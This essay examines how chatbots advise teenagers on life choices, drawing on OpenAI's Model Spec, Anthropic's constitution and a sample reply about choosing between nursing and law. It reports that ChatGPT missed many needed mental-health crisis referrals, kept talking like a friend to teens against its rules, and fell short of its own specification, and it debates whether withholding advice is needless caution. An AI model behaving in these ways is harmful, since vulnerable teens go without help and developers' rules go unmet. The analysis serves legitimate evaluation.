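OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) applies the idea of withholding a verdict to personal decisions. When someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI wrote, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh pros and cons rather than give an answer. The company said that new behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" would follow soon.

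OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as guidance for situations that instructions don't cover. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

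The new text addresses two opposite failures. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse", while one that aims for immediate approval is of little use where people most need it. The model should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had more time to think, and it can raise these points. It should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one already made. OpenAI's example is a person who might later regret an angry email.

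This is close to proportionate influence on questions of value, since the model supplies considerations and the user weighs them. But the example is easy, because most people would want a warning before sending an angry email. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A student who wants to study law mainly to please a parent would be a harder case, because the model has to decide whether to mention that motive, and how often.

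Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue, with OpenAI's rules. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That test works well for a student who uses Claude to look up entry grades, but it is harder to apply when the choice itself will change what the student would endorse, as emigrating might.

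OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: putting their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, treating them neither condescendingly nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. Most of the detail concerns dangers such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual role-play. The commitments clearly affect advice about courses or relationships, but they leave open whether a model should tell a seventeen-year-old which course to choose.

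The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. In a statement published by OpenAI, its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that young people may benefit from AI if they balance it with human interaction, and that their experiences with it should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults" to encourage critical review and independent thinking. Discussing a chatbot's advice with an adult is a sensible way to catch both kinds of error. But the teenager needs an adult to talk to, and many who ask chatbots about their mental health tell nobody. Close supervision could also deter teenagers who ask a chatbot because their parents won't see the question.

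### Do the models behave that way?

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an independent study, also found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications, using the developers' own models as judges. The tested models are now old, and their behaviour on personal advice could be much better or worse than the average across so many statements.

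The most relevant recent test concerns ChatGPT for Teens, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes its purpose as helping teenagers learn, think critically and use AI with confidence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", for everyone under 18. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses.

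In tests after the launch, several of the failures involved the designs above. ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the referrals that testers judged necessary for users in a mental health crisis. It still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, although OpenAI's under-18 rules should curb this. Its Study mode gives hints instead of answers, but teenagers could skip the tutoring with a button marked "Show me the answer". Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the user claimed to be 13. Protections that depend on knowing the user's age therefore miss teenagers who lie about it when they register.

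These are mostly failures of safety rather than of advice. A missed crisis referral is far more serious than an overconfident salary forecast, and a chatbot could do badly at one and well at the other. Neither test measured how often a model tells a teenager which life choice to make, or whether the teenager follows that advice. A simple audit could measure the first by having testers pose as seventeen-year-olds with a range of dilemmas and count how often the model recommends an option, how often it asks about priorities first, and whether its forecasts include ranges.

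### Which of two courses?

Suppose a 17-year-old has offers to study nursing and law and asks a chatbot which to take. The chatbot first asks which way the student is leaning, and the student chooses law, but only just. With invented figures, a good reply might then read:

> I estimate that 80 to 90 in 100 students finish the nursing course and 85 to 95 in 100 finish the law course. Both universities publish their completion rates, so you can check those. I also estimate that five years after graduating, half of nursing graduates earn between 31,000 and 38,000, and half of law graduates earn between 27,000 and 52,000. If you picked one of each at random, the law graduate would earn more about six times in ten. The pay figures describe people who graduated years ago, and I'm much less sure they will hold for you. I can't tell you how much any of this should matter. Would you rather have a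 steady income or a chance of a high one? How would you feel about night shifts, or long hours at a desk? Is there anything you would miss about either course if you turned it down? If a predictable income matters most to you, nursing looks better on these figures. If you want a chance of high pay and could accept not getting it, law does. Before you decide, it could help to talk to a second-year student on each course and ask what surprised them. When do you have to reply to the offers?

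The ranges show the student how much chance affects which degree leads to higher pay. Law graduates earn 5,000 a year more on average, but their pay varies far more than nursing graduates' pay. If pay follows a bell curve in both groups, the nursing graduate would still earn more about 40% of the time. A reply that gave only averages would have made law's lead seem decisive.

The reply also makes its advice conditional, telling the student what follows from each priority without guessing which one they hold. If the student answers that they hate uncertainty about money and wouldn't mind night shifts, the chatbot can reasonably say that nursing fits better on those two points, but that a strong interest in legal work could outweigh them. The student then knows which assumption to change if the conclusion feels wrong.

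A reply like this can still steer the student. Its first question is about income, which may suggest that pay matters most, and it leaves out the debts, friends and family circumstances that a relative would think of. A student could also skip to the sentence that favours the course they already want. Researchers could test the format by giving some applicants a plain verdict and others this kind of reply, with the same facts in both. A week later, they could compare how accurately each group remembers the facts, how many have checked them, and how many have changed their choice.

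### Paternalism, evasion and people with nobody else to ask

A seventeen-year-old who asks for a recommendation and receives a list of questions may feel that the chatbot is treating them like a child. Compulsory friction invites this complaint because it overrides the user's request for their own good. Optional friction avoids the complaint, but the "Show me the answer" button shows how easily users can bypass it. A reasonable compromise is to let users skip any step except where the action is hard to undo, and to keep firmer defaults for younger teenagers. Recommending something right away can be paternalistic too. A chatbot that recommends law without asking what the student wants has substituted its own priorities for the student's, even if the student is happy to receive an answer.

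The charge of evasion is stronger against a blanket rule that chatbots should withhold direct advice. If a course doesn't lead to the licence a student needs, the chatbot should say so plainly and advise against it. Weighing pros and cons, as in OpenAI's break-up example, may help someone whose boyfriend forgets birthdays, but someone whose boyfriend threatens them needs to hear that they are in danger and where to get help. How firmly a chatbot advises should depend on how reliable it is on the particular point, and sometimes it can be very reliable on the point that matters most.

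Young people with no other advisor have the most to lose from weaker advice. In Greubel's experiment, the neutral chatbot's good advice greatly improved the choices of the people who did worst alone. Delaying the advice, charging for it or refusing to give a verdict would remove much of that benefit. These young people are also more exposed to bad advice, because nobody else is there to disagree with it. Referring them to "a trusted adult" may not help. They would gain more from a chatbot that answers factual questions directly, links to the official source and makes a serious case for the option they are inclined to reject, which are the parts of a second opinion that a machine can supply.
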